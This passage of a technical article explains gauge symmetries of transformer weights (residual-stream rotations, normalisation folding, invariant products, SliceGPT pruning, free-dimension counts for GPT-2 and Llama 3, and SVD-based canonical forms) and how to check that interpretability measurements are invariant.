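Without normalisation, any invertible d×d matrix G could change the residual stream's coordinates, with writing matrices becoming WG and reading matrices becoming G⁻¹W. Lengths and angles within the stream would then be arbitrary, and only products of a writing matrix with a reading matrix would stay invariant. One example is W_down W_up, where W_down belongs to one MLP and W_up to a later one. This product measures how strongly each neuron in the first MLP feeds each neuron in the second.

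Normalisation reduces the group to O(d), so more products are invariant. For two writing matrices W₁ and W₂, an orthogonal matrix Q changes W₁W₂^T to W₁QQ^T W₂^T, which is the same matrix because QQ^T = I. Its entries are the inner products between the vectors that the two layers write.

These inner products affect the function because of the norm in the denominator. Let the stream be a sum of written vectors, x = Σ_i z_i w_i, where z_i is the amount of vector w_i. Let r be a column of a reading matrix with the gains folded in. Ignoring ε, the value that the layer reads is

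norm(x) r = √d · Σ_i z_i (w_i r) / √(Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (w_i w_j^T))

The numerator contains only writer-reader products, and the denominator only writer-writer products. Together, these products determine all the weights that touch the stream, up to a rotation. Let W be the tall matrix of rank d that stacks all the writing matrices, and let R hold all the folded reading matrices side by side. If a second model has W′W′^T = WW^T, then W′ = WQ for some Q in O(d). If it also has W′R′ = WR, then WQR′ = WR, so R′ = Q^T R. Reader-reader products are also invariant, but they add no information.

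These products are invariant under rotations of the stream, but the heads and neurons they connect have their own gauge freedoms. A full invariant must be unchanged under those freedoms too.

In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) use rotation to hide a user's tokens from the server that runs the model. The user rotates the token vectors by a secret Q and sends them to the server, which runs a correspondingly rotated model. In models they fine-tuned on medical abstracts, this reduced how often an attacker's ten guesses included the right token from over 35% to at most 1.3%. They warn that the server can still see vector lengths, distances between vectors and attention scores, which are invariant under the rotation.

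### When a cosine between two directions is legitimate

The cosine between two directions in the stream is invariant if both are in the same coordinates, because rotations preserve angles and a common scale cancels. Several conditions follow from the freedoms above:

- For a reading direction, the gains must be folded in first. The column (1, 1) behind gains of 2 and 1 reads the same thing as (2, 1) behind gains of 1. Its cosine with the written vector (1, −1) is 0 in the first form and 0.32 in the second.
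- In a LayerNorm model, both vectors need their all-ones component removed.
- The directions themselves must be well defined. An MLP neuron has a definite output direction, up to a sign in SwiGLU layers. A single row of W_O does not, because the freedom B mixes the rows of a head. The subspace that the rows span is well defined, and so are the angles between two such subspaces.

An invariant cosine can still have little effect on the model. Two written vectors influence each other only through the length of the stream. If they are the entire stream and each has length 1, their sum has length 1.41 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are parallel. If the stream also contains a part of length 10 perpendicular to both, the total length is 10.10 when they are perpendicular and 10.20 when they are parallel, a difference of 1%. So in late layers, where the stream is long, the cosine between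 two small contributions may barely affect the model's output. The cosine between a written vector and a reading direction matters more directly because it appears in the numerator.

### One denominator for every subspace

Researchers often describe the stream as holding separate kinds of information in separate subspaces, such as a token's identity in one and its position in another. A head can select one subspace with its reading matrices, but normalisation has already divided the whole vector by its length. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* describes the resulting interference. If x = x_pos + x_type, a head that reads only position receives

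√d · x_pos / |x_pos + x_type|

After normalisation, the length of the position part depends on the token's type, even when the position and type subspaces are perpendicular. If x_pos has length 3 and x_type has length 4, the position part is 0.60 times as long as the whole normalised vector. If x_type instead has length 1, the ratio is 0.95.

Interference in the query multiplies all of a head's attention scores by the same factor, making its attention sharper or more diffuse. Interference in the keys can change which token gets the most attention. Suppose two tokens would score 5 and 4.5 if their streams were equally long. If the second token's stream is 15% shorter, its score rises to 5.3 and it gets more attention than the first.

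The paper proves that the subspaces are fully independent only if they are mutually perpendicular and the part of the vector in each has constant length. Without normalisation, linear independence would be enough. In the paper's transformers, which were trained to add numbers, about 90% of the vectors had lengths within 20% of the typical value. Artificially changing the lengths by up to about 10% made attention switch to a different token in 1% of cases. This result measures how sensitive small arithmetic models are to interference, but not how often interference causes errors in language models.

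Normalising the queries, keys and values instead would relax the conditions. In the same experiments, models with this design performed about as well on familiar problems but worse on problems outside the training distribution.

The shared denominator also complicates deletion experiments. Removing one contribution to the stream changes the length of the whole vector, which rescales the input to every later layer, including layers whose reading directions are perpendicular to the deleted part.

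### Deleting part of the stream

Ashkboos and colleagues used the rotation freedom to make language models smaller. They rotate the stream so that a direction carrying little signal lies along a coordinate axis, then delete that coordinate. This removes a column from every writing matrix and a row from every reading matrix. Only the deletion changes the model's function, because the rotation is exact.

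SliceGPT chooses the rotation by principal component analysis. It runs sample text through the model, computes the matrix C = Σ x^T x from the row vectors x at each layer, and uses the eigenvectors of C as the new axes. Because the principal components differ between layers, it uses a separate rotation for each block. It then inserts a matrix Q₁^T Q₂ into each skip connection to convert from one block's axes (Q₁) to the next block's (Q₂).

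This choice of axes does not depend on the coordinates in which the model was stored. Rotating the stream by Q beforehand changes C to Q^T CQ and rotates its eigenvectors in the same way, so the method deletes the same directions. Ashkboos and colleagues had first planned to compare their method with one that deletes the columns or rows of smallest norm, a choice that does depend on the coordinates. That alternative raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, into the thousands after a few deletions.

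The table shows the perplexity of models after slicing, where lower is better. For comparison, it includes SparseGPT, an earlier method that sets two of every four weights to zero.

| Model | Original | 25% sliced | 30% sliced | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 9.85 | 10.22 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 8.12 | 8.69 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 4.98 |

With 25% slicing and no further training, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average score on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, Llama-2 70B kept 96%, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. The sliced Llama-2 70B ran on three 40 GB GPUs instead of four and used 66% of the original's computation time. Multiplying by the skip matrices at every step offsets some of the saving.

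Using an exact symmetry also requires accurate arithmetic. When Ashkboos and colleagues computed the eigenvectors from the same amount of sample text but in single precision instead of double, the perplexity of Llama-2 70B at 25% slicing rose from 4.89 to 7.01.

Principal component analysis measures the stream's variance along each direction. This variance doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it is an incomplete measure of how much the model relies on a direction, because a small component can have a large effect on the output. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, therefore also estimated how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes along each direction, and used both quantities to choose which directions to delete. At 30% slicing of Llama-3.2-3B, their method gave a perplexity of 30.14, compared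 with 57.17 for SliceGPT and 11.76 for the original model. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 49.43%, compared with 47.40% for SliceGPT and 60.55% for the original. Their method had lower perplexity than SliceGPT on all five models they tested, at every level of slicing.

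## Combining the freedoms, counting them and checking them on a model

The freedoms of heads, neurons and the residual stream often change the same matrices. For example, B mixes the rows of W_O and the stream rotation Q mixes its columns, so a gauge transformation of the whole model turns W_O into B⁻¹W_O Q. B and Q act on opposite sides of the matrix, so they can be applied in either order.

Each side of a matrix has an index with its own group. The table shows which indices an invariant may pair.

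| Index | Group | Allowed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key coordinate of a head | GL(d_h) | W_Q with the same head's W_K |
| The same coordinate with RoPE | a nonzero complex number per plane | a plane of W_Q with the same plane of W_K |
| Value-output coordinate of a head | GL(d_h) | W_V with the same head's W_O |
| SwiGLU neuron | a nonzero number per neuron | the up vector with the same neuron's output vector |
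| GELU neuron | none | no pairing needed |
| Stream coordinate | O(d) | any reading or writing matrix with any other |

The table applies to reading matrices with the gains already folded in. In a LayerNorm model, one must also remove the all-ones direction from every stream index.

### The rule for invariants

Contracting two indices means setting them equal and summing over them, as matrix multiplication does. An index that GL acts on must be contracted with its dual, which changes by the inverse matrix. An index that O(n) acts on may be contracted with any other index that the same O(n) acts on, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose. A quantity is invariant if all its GL and O(n) indices are contracted in this way.

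This rule rests on the first fundamental theorem of invariant theory, which Hermann Weyl set out for these groups in the 1930s. By the theorem, any polynomial in the weights that stays constant under the group is a combination of such contractions. Invariants that are not polynomials, such as cosines and singular values, can be built from these contractions.

Under GL, every polynomial invariant can have the same value on two different orbits, as happens with the orbits of (5, 0) and (0, 5) in the two-weight network. This does not happen when the factors have full rank.

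The rule helps with the common question of how strongly one head's output feeds a later head's query. The obvious measure, the first head's W_O times the second head's W_Q, contracts the stream index correctly but leaves one index that B transforms and one that A transforms. The next table uses heads of width 1 in a stream of width 2 and applies B = 3 to the first head and A = 10 to the second.

| | Before | After |
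|---|---|---|
| First head: W_V, W_O | (1, 0), (3, 4) | (3, 0), (1, 1.33) |
| Second head: W_Q, W_K | (1, 0), (0, 2) | (10, 0), (0, 0.2) |
| W_O W_Q | 3 | 10 |
| W_V W_O W_Q W_K^T | [0 6; 0 0] | [0 6; 0 0] |

The product of the first head's W_O and the second head's W_Q can take any nonzero value here, so it doesn't measure the connection between the heads. Multiplying it by W_V on the left and W_K^T on the right contracts the remaining head indices and gives the first head's OV matrix times the second head's QK matrix. With RoPE, the complex matrix C_k of each plane replaces the QK matrix.

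The two outer indices of this product still belong to the residual stream, so a rotation changes its entries. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is invariant because it contracts each outer index with itself. Multiplying the product by the embedding matrix on both sides instead gives a table of token pairs. No group acts on the vocabulary indices, so they don't need to be contracted.

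If the assumed group is too small, some quantities will look invariant when they aren't. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list the same head products as invariants, but give the query-key freedom as O(d_h), with one rotation applied to both matrices. If that were the whole freedom, W_Q W_Q^T and the lengths of queries would also be invariant, but a general invertible A changes both.

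### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d = 768, d_h = 64 and d_ff = 3,072. It uses GELU, LayerNorm, learned position vectors and biases. Its attention products have

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

free dimensions. Van Nierop adds the 293,761 dimensions of the stream rotation, for a total of 1,473,409, and does not count biases. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, the key and value biases contribute 2d redundant parameters per layer, or 18,432 in this model. That brings the total to 1,491,841, which is 1.20% of the model's 124,439,808 parameters.

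This total needs two corrections. GPT-2 ties its unembedding to its embedding, so the stream can't rotate freely unless the final gains are equal or the model stores the two matrices separately. The total also leaves out the freedoms from LayerNorm. The next table includes them and assumes unequal final gains.

| Freedom | Tied, as released | Stored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key and value-output products | 1,179,648 | 1,179,648 |
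| Key and value biases | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| Gains and biases of the norms | 36,864 | 38,400 |
| All-ones direction | 111,640 | 161,897 |
| Shift between token and position vectors | 0 | 767 |
| Stream rotation | 0 | 293,761 |
| Total | 1,346,584 | 1,692,905 |
| Share of parameters | 1.08% | 1.04% |

The third row counts 768 gains and 768 biases for each of the 24 norms inside the blocks, because the next layer's weights and biases can absorb any change to them. The all-ones direction contributes one dimension for each writing vector, reading column and position vector. Each layer has 3,842 writing vectors (including two output biases) and 5,376 reading columns, and the model has 1,024 position vectors.

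Storing the unembedding separately adds 38,597,376 parameters. It frees the final norm's gains and bias, and the all-ones part of each of the 50,257 token vectors. One can also add a vector to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector. The unembedding has no bias, so its all-ones direction must compensate for changes to the final norm's bias and adds no further freedom.

### A Llama-type model with 8 billion parameters

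Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, d = 4,096, d_ff = 14,336, and 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all of width 128. It has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and no biases. These sizes give 8,030,261,248 parameters.

| Freedom | Calculation | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key planes | 32 × 8 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Value-output products | 32 × 8 × 128² | 4,194,304 |
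| SwiGLU scales | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Gains of the norms | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Stream rotation | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 |
| Total | | 13,338,624 |

The free dimensions total 0.17% of the parameter count, and the stream rotation accounts for 63% of them. With neither RoPE nor shared keys and values, the attention products alone would have 33,554,432 free dimensions.

Ignoring RoPE can make the count much too high. Van Nierop gives 201 million redundant dimensions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, using the general formula for queries and keys. RoPE restricts the query-key freedom to one complex number per plane, which lowers the count by about 83 million.

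If the list of freedoms is complete, the number of parameters minus the number of free dimensions is the number of independent ways the weights can affect the function. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* justifies this subtraction for the freedoms of the heads by showing that the orbits of generic weights fit together smoothly. This count also gives an upper limit on the learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is.

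A rotation of the residual stream can change every entry of every matrix that reads from or writes to it, which in Llama 3 8B is every matrix in the model. The small percentages therefore do not mean that 99% of individual weights are meaningful as they stand.

### Checking a transformation numerically

A numerical test can catch mistakes both in the derivation of a freedom and in the code that applies it:

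1. Load the model in double precision, turn off dropout, and record its logits (the scores before the final softmax) on several texts. Include long texts if the model uses RoPE.
2. Draw a random transformation with a moderate condition number, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. One way is to multiply a random rotation, a diagonal matrix with entries between ½ and 2, and another random rotation. This keeps the condition number at 4 or below. A 64 by 64 matrix of independent normal entries typically has one in the hundreds, which amplifies rounding error.
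3. Apply the transformation to the weights and biases, and record the logits again.
4. Compare the largest difference with the typical size of the logits. In double precision, it should be many orders of magnitude smaller.
5. Repeat the test with a transformation that should fail, such as changing W_Q by A without changing W_K.

The control in step 5 shows whether the test can detect an error. For example, if the code never loaded the changed weights, both the valid and invalid transformations would appear to preserve the output.

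Wang and Wang ran this kind of test on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, and invalid ones produced large errors. They take this as support for their theorem that attention has no further freedom. The experiment is strong evidence that the listed transformations work in real models, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because there could be valid transformations that nobody has tried.

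Gradients provide another check for the key bias, because a bias that has no effect on the output must have zero gradient. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* reports that in small language models trained on Shakespeare, the key biases had numerically zero gradients with every optimiser tested, while the query biases had small gradients that were probably not zero.

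### Common mistakes

Most failures of a valid transformation come from the number format or the implementation:

- Low precision. The bfloat16 format keeps only two to three significant digits, so rounding the transformed weights changes the function slightly. Running the test in double precision separates this effect from a real error.
- Unfolded gains. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, treats the full rotation group as only approximate in transformers, with an error that depends on the spread of the RMSNorm gains. Folding the gains in first removes this error.
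- Forgotten biases. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the rule that the query bias changes by A and the key bias by A^−T, along with their matrices. Without RoPE, forgetting the key bias has no effect, so a test can pass despite this mistake. Forgetting the query or value bias changes the output.
- The wrong RoPE pairs. Some implementations rotate neighbouring coordinates together, while others pair coordinate i with coordinate i + d_h/2. A transformation built for one layout mixes different planes in the other.
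- Transposed storage. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores the transpose of the matrix in the row-vector formulas, so A must multiply the stored matrix from the other side, as A^T.

Testing with rotations alone can miss a mistake in the inverse. If A is a rotation, A^−T equals A, so code that wrongly applies A to both W_Q and W_K still passes the test. A matrix with unequal singular values exposes the error. With grouped-query attention, the test should also use a different A for each key head, to check that the code assigns query heads to the right groups.

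### What nobody has proved

The completeness theorems for attention cover one layer at a time. Wang and Wang extend theirs to a whole model by taking the product of the layers' groups. This product leaves out the stream rotation, which changes what each layer computes but not what the model computes. The product therefore can't be the full group when the embeddings can also change. *ARO* (2026) observes that most work on transformer symmetries concerns the query-key products inside each block rather than the coupling between layers through the stream.

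Even with the rotation added, the product may not include every gauge freedom, because the theorems for single layers assume that a layer can receive any vector. In GPT-2 small, the first block can receive only 51,463,168 different token vectors (50,257 tokens × 1,024 positions). Later layers can receive more, but still a finite number.

Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, no existing work fully characterises the symmetries across the layers of deep models. There are proofs for some simpler networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists results for deep MLPs with sigmoid, tanh and certain polynomial activations, but only partial results for ReLU.

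The nearest result for deep attention comes from Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*. They study stacked attention layers without softmax, skip connections or MLPs, whose outputs are polynomials in the weights and inputs. Under an assumption about the layer widths, they prove that almost all weight settings have only three kinds of freedom:

- a scale factor for each layer;
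- an invertible matrix between each layer's queries and keys;
- an invertible matrix between each layer's output and the next layer's input.

In a transformer, softmax removes the first of these freedoms, because halving the values no longer cancels doubling the scores. Skip connections and normalisation reduce the third to a single rotation of the whole residual stream. Henry and colleagues also conjecture the full list of freedoms for deep attention with softmax. They prove it for one layer and support the deep case with numerical experiments.

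For a small transformer, one can test the list of freedoms by computing the rank of the matrix of output gradients, as Grigsby and colleagues did for ReLU networks. The number of parameters minus this rank is an upper limit on the number of free dimensions, and the known transformations give a lower limit. If the two limits agree, the list is missing no continuous freedom at those weights, although weights in separate orbits could still compute the same function. The gradient matrix for GPT-2 is far too large for this test, so the totals for both models are lower limits.

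## Computing invariants and choosing a canonical form

The QK and OV matrices of a head have d² entries each, but anyone with a checkpoint can compute their invariants without forming them. The main tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes a matrix as U S V^T, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and S is diagonal and holds the singular values in decreasing order. For the QK matrix of a head without RoPE, the steps are:

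1. Fold the normalisation. Multiply each reading matrix on the left by the gains Γ. In a LayerNorm model, also fold the norm's bias into the next layer's bias, then subtract the mean from every reading column and every writing row.
2. Compute a QR decomposition of each factor, W_Q = P₁T₁ and W_K = P₂T₂. P₁ and P₂ are d by d_h with perpendicular columns of length 1, and T₁ and T₂ are d_h by d_h and upper triangular.
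3. Compute the SVD of the small matrix T₁T₂^T = U′ S V′^T.
4. Set U = P₁U′ and V = P₂V′. Then W_Q W_K^T = U S V^T.

For an OV matrix, W_V and W_O^T replace W_Q and W_K. The computation scales as d·d_h² instead of d³, which is about a thousand times less work for a head of Llama 3 8B. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, uses an SVD of each factor instead of the QR in step 2 (*Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py*, 2025) and gets the same result.

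With RoPE, each plane's query-key matrix C_k has rank one, so its only nonzero singular value is the length of u_k times the length of v_k, and no decomposition is needed to find it. The SVD of W_Q W_K^T would describe the query-key scores only at relative position zero.

### A worked example

Take a head with d = 3 and d_h = 2 whose gains are already folded.

| Matrix | Value |
|---|---|
| W_Q | [1 5; 2 7; 2 4] |
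| W_K | [2 2; 10 −2; 11 −1] |
| T₁ | [3 9; 0 3] |
| T₂ | [15 −1.8; 0 2.4] |
| T₁T₂^T | [28.8 21.6; −5.4 7.2] |

The two rows of the last matrix are perpendicular, so their lengths, 36 and 9, are the singular values, and U′ is the identity. The columns of U are (1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3, and the columns of V are (2, 1, 2)/3 and (2, −2, −1)/3.

These numbers are not apparent from the stored weights. The columns of W_Q have lengths 3 and 9.5, which suggests that the second query coordinate matters more, but the columns of W_K have lengths 15 and 3, which suggests the opposite.

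### What the singular values and vectors mean

For normalised vectors x and y, the head's score is

(1/√d_h) Σ_i s_i (x · u_i)(y · v_i)

In a QK matrix, each singular value s_i is the strength of one channel, which multiplies the query token's component along u_i by the key token's component along v_i. Since normalised vectors have length at most √d, no score can exceed s₁d/√d_h. In an OV matrix, the head reads the component along u_i and writes s_i times that amount along v_i.

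The changes A and B preserve the product and therefore its SVD. A rotation Q of the stream turns U into Q^T U and V into Q^T V but leaves S unchanged, so the singular values are invariant and the singular vectors are equivariant. The entries of a singular vector depend on the arbitrary choice of basis for the stream, but its cosine with a token embedding or with another head's writing direction does not. If ε is negligible, the stream's overall scale is also free. Changing it multiplies all OV singular values in the model by a common factor, so only their ratios are meaningful.

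Singular vectors also have a sign ambiguity, because replacing u_i and v_i with −u_i and −v_i gives the same product. An analyst therefore needs to interpret the two vectors together. In a QK matrix, a channel raises the score when both components are positive or both are negative, so one pair of singular vectors can match two different kinds of token.

If two singular values are equal, applying the same rotation to the two u vectors and the two v vectors gives an equally valid SVD. If they are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of [2 0; 0 1] turns its singular vectors by 0.6 degrees. The same addition to [1.01 0; 0 1] turns them by 32 degrees, although both singular values move by only about 0.006. In such cases the subspace the vectors span is still well defined, but the individual vectors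 are not.

All of this relies on Euclidean length in the stream, which RMSNorm divides by, so the norm's gains are folded into the weights first. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1 and the folded QK matrix is [2 0; 0 1]. Because the gains apply on both the query and key sides, the raw QK matrix is then [0.5 0; 0 1], which makes the stronger channel appear weaker.

The composition score of Elhage and colleagues is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product of two heads' matrices, divided by the product of the two matrices' norms. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, report that weight preprocessing changes the score substantially. They also object that the score changes when one inserts an invertible d by d matrix and its inverse between the two heads. That objection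 applies to raw weights, but after folding, the architecture allows only rotations there, which leave the score unchanged.

Their alternative ignores singular values and compares only the subspaces two heads write to and read from, by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. The subspace measure more clearly linked heads that earlier work had assigned to the same task. It is invariant under A and B, but it still requires folding in the gains, which change the subspace a head reads from. It also gives a head's weakest channel the same weight as its strongest.

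### Canonical forms

An invariant is enough to answer many questions, but some tasks, such as plotting a matrix or storing a model in a standard form, need actual weights. The table lists the common rules for choosing a canonical form, assuming full rank and distinct singular values.

| Form | Rule | Still free |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced factors | W_Q^T W_Q = W_K^T W_K | a rotation per head |
| Balanced SVD factors | W_Q = U S^½, W_K = V S^½ | signs |
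| One-sided SVD factors | W_V = U S, W_O = V^T | signs |
| Phase-aligned rotary planes | u_k and v_k equally long, a chosen entry of v_k real and positive | nothing |
| Unit-norm ReLU inputs | every w has length 1 | order of neurons |
| Principal-component stream | C = Σ x^T x is diagonal | signs |
| Centred unembedding | every row of W_U sums to zero | nothing |

Balanced factors have the smallest total squared weight on the orbit. To see that they are a stationary point, change W_Q by I + tX and W_K by the inverse transpose, for a small number t and any matrix X. The total squared weight then changes at the rate

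2 tr(X (W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K))

which is zero for every X only if the factors are balanced. In the worked example, the stored factors have a total squared weight of 333. The balanced SVD factors are W_Q = [2 2; 4 1; 4 −2] and W_K = [4 2; 2 −2; 4 −1], whose total is 90, twice the sum of the singular values. Weight decay therefore pulls training towards balance. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, construct balanced factors in the same way, by splitting each singular value evenly between the two sides.

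Even when balanced, W_Q and W_K can still rotate together. The SVD removes this freedom by giving each channel its own coordinate. For values and outputs, the one-sided version has a practical advantage because multiplying by V^T preserves length, so a head's averaged value vector has the same length as the vector the head adds to the stream.

With RoPE, neither SVD form can be used for queries and keys, because both would mix rotary planes. One can instead equalise the lengths of u_k and v_k in each plane and fix a phase. When several query heads share a key head, u_k stacks the vectors from all of those query heads. Gao and colleagues choose the phases to simplify compression. They find the single complex direction that best summarises the keys of all key heads at one frequency, then fold its phases into the query and key weights. This leaves the attention function unchanged, and compression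 to one direction per frequency then needs only real coefficients.

For ReLU neurons, the rule is to divide w and b by the length of w and multiply v by that same length. The earlier example neuron, with w = (1, −2), b = 1 and v = (4, 2), then has b = 0.45 and v = (8.94, 4.47). The new v has length 10, which is the invariant product of the original lengths of w and v. The same rule works for the up vector u in SwiGLU neurons, with an additional choice of sign, while GELU neurons need no such rule.

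The principal-component basis, used in SliceGPT, orders the residual stream's coordinates by how much of the signal they carry, but it depends on the sample text. The eigenvectors of W_E^T W_E give an alternative basis that needs no data.

Centring the unembedding relies on a freedom that exists only if we treat the probabilities, not the scores, as the model's output. Adding the same vector to every column of W_U shifts all the scores at a given position by the same amount, which the final softmax cancels. Centring removes the part common to all columns, so a component that raises every score equally no longer appears to favour a particular word.

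A canonical form makes weights comparable, but its coordinates have no meaning beyond the rule that produced them. For the worked example, another valid rule requires the first two rows of W_Q to be the identity, which gives W_Q = [1 0; 0 1; −2 2] and W_K = [12 18; 0 6; 6 15]. In this form, the first query coordinate does not depend on the second coordinate of the stream, but only because the rule forces that entry of W_Q to be zero. The balanced factors of the same head have no zeros.

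Canonical forms can also be unstable, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the function can rotate the SVD factors by a large angle. A large distance between two canonical forms therefore does not show that the functions are far apart. Comparing the products themselves avoids this problem.

### What interpretability software does on loading

Many published analyses used weights that a library had already transformed. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* lists four steps that are on by default in its processing function:

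- folding the normalisation into the next layer;
- centring the matrices that write to the stream;
- centring the unembedding;
- moving each head's value bias into the layer's output bias.

For RMSNorm models, the documentation says to turn off the bias folding and centring that accompany the first step.

A fifth step, off by default, replaces each head's factors with SVD factors, balanced for queries and keys and one-sided for values and outputs. Because standard processing skips this step, it leaves the individual entries of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O as arbitrary as before. Applying this step to the queries and keys of a RoPE model would change the function the model computes.

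The default weight processing in TransformerLens changed in April 2026. The old loader folded and centred the weights automatically, while the new one keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The same analysis can now give different singular values and cosines depending on the loader, so anyone reporting a measurement should state which processing they used.

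*TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the guide to that function, recommends it for studying how components contribute to the scores and for measuring lengths in the stream. It warns that the function changes the weights in place, cannot be undone without reloading, and should run only once. Centring the unembedding shifts the scores but does not change the probabilities. The guide instead says that processed models do not reproduce the original scores because folding changes the weights, although its own table calls folding mathematically equivalent.

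Rounding is a greater concern in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many expert MLPs, because a tiny error can change which experts the router picks. *Special Cases*, another page of the library's documentation, reports that Mixtral's scores in half precision differed from the original's with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and suggests skipping the processing for such models.

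### Reading features from singular vectors

Because singular vectors do not depend on the choice of factors, several studies treat them as candidates for the features a head uses. *From Weights to Concepts* does this for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It interprets each left singular vector of an OV matrix as something the head reads and the matching right singular vector as something it writes.

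*Traveling Words* (2023) compared the singular vectors of OV matrices with token embeddings, trying both signs of each vector. It found heads whose vectors corresponded to gender words, place names, jobs and industries, or punctuation, and these themes matched how the heads transformed individual tokens. But it found no interpretable pattern in any head of layer 0, and in only one head of layer 5, whose themes were politics and chemistry.

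*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines when the method should work. Its first test uses a small model whose true features were known. The model's attention head had to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the first left and right singular vectors of the QK matrix matched these two features. That model's features were spread equally in all directions, but the paper proves that the match still holds approximately when the inner products between features are small enough. When features are correlated, the top singular vectors instead match "whitened" features, which are the original features transformed to remove their correlations. Features in language are often correlated, so a singular vector may be a distorted version of the true feature.

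In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi tested whether singular directions matter for behaviour. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions on each of three tasks: naming the recipient in a sentence about giving, continuing with a larger number, and choosing a pronoun.

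| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 8.7% | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Larger number | 4.8% | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the directions suffices, but the exact-match score of 0.33 on the number task does not support this well. Also, in the OV and MLP matrices, the method feeds activations from an altered prompt into the other directions rather than deleting them. The result therefore shows which directions carry the difference between the two prompts, not that the model could run on 9% of its directions.

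The learned masks preserved predictions much better than keeping the same number of directions with the largest singular values. A singular value measures how strongly a head can act on an input along that direction, but real inputs may have only a small component there. *SVD-Attention* (2026) therefore looks for the channels of a QK matrix that real inputs leave unused, to remove them.

In one attention head that helps name the recipient, Ahmad and colleagues found singular directions that appear to have different roles. The first responds almost only to the first token of a text. The seventh separates names (average activation +3.5) from action words (−4.4). The 28th responds to names wherever they occur. The researchers acknowledge that singular directions are not guaranteed to correspond to separate functions, and that they tested only GPT-2 small on standard tasks.

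They append a constant 1 to every input and include the biases in the matrix before decomposing it. The key bias is redundant in GPT-2 but contributes to this QK matrix, so changing it would change the singular vectors without changing the model's output. The optional SVD step in TransformerLens combines biases and weights in the same way. Setting the key bias to zero before the decomposition removes the problem.

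A more basic limit is that a head has at most d_h pairs of singular vectors, and the vectors on each side are perpendicular. If a head handles more features than that, or features that are not perpendicular, the SVD can only return mixtures of them. A better set of directions would not fully solve this. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the model reads and writes features through narrow matrices, so even with a perfect list of features, the computed weight between two of them can include interference from others.

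### Computing with invariants directly

François and Ravera propose avoiding canonical forms by building transformers from invariant quantities. In one version, the attention score between two tokens is a learned function of their inner product and their two squared lengths, so rotating the stream does not change any score. The head then averages the token vectors themselves. The drawback is that the layer has no value or output matrices, which would break the rotational symmetry unless they were constrained.

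In another version, they keep ordinary token vectors but express them in the principal axes of the current sequence. They note that these axes are again ambiguous in sign and when singular values are equal. The axes also depend on every token in the sequence, so adding a token at the end changes the coordinates of all the earlier ones, which is awkward for a model that generates text from left to right.

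For the weights, François and Ravera suggest training the OV matrix as a single d by d matrix and using a truncated SVD after each step to bring its rank back to d_h. In GPT-2 small, this matrix has six times as many entries as the two factors it replaces combined. They also offer a more compact version that stores the matrix as a product of two narrow ones, but this brings back the GL(d_h) freedom that the proposal was meant to remove. They present the work as a mathematical framework and report no experiments, so it is unknown whether any of these designs would train faster or perform better than a standard transformer.

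## Testing whether a reported measurement is invariant

Published measurements rarely come with a proof that they are invariant, so a reader has to check. The check has four steps:

1. Name the object and the place in the network where the analyst reads it. "The similarity of two tokens" is too vague, but "the cosine between two tokens' keys in one head" is specific enough.
2. List the gauge transformations that act at that place. The matrix A changes a head's queries and keys but not the residual stream, while the rotation Q changes the stream but not the queries and keys.
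3. Work out whether any of these transformations changes the measurement. For a quantity built from weights, the contraction rule gives the answer.
4. Apply a random transformation to the model, confirm that the logits stay the same, and repeat the measurement.

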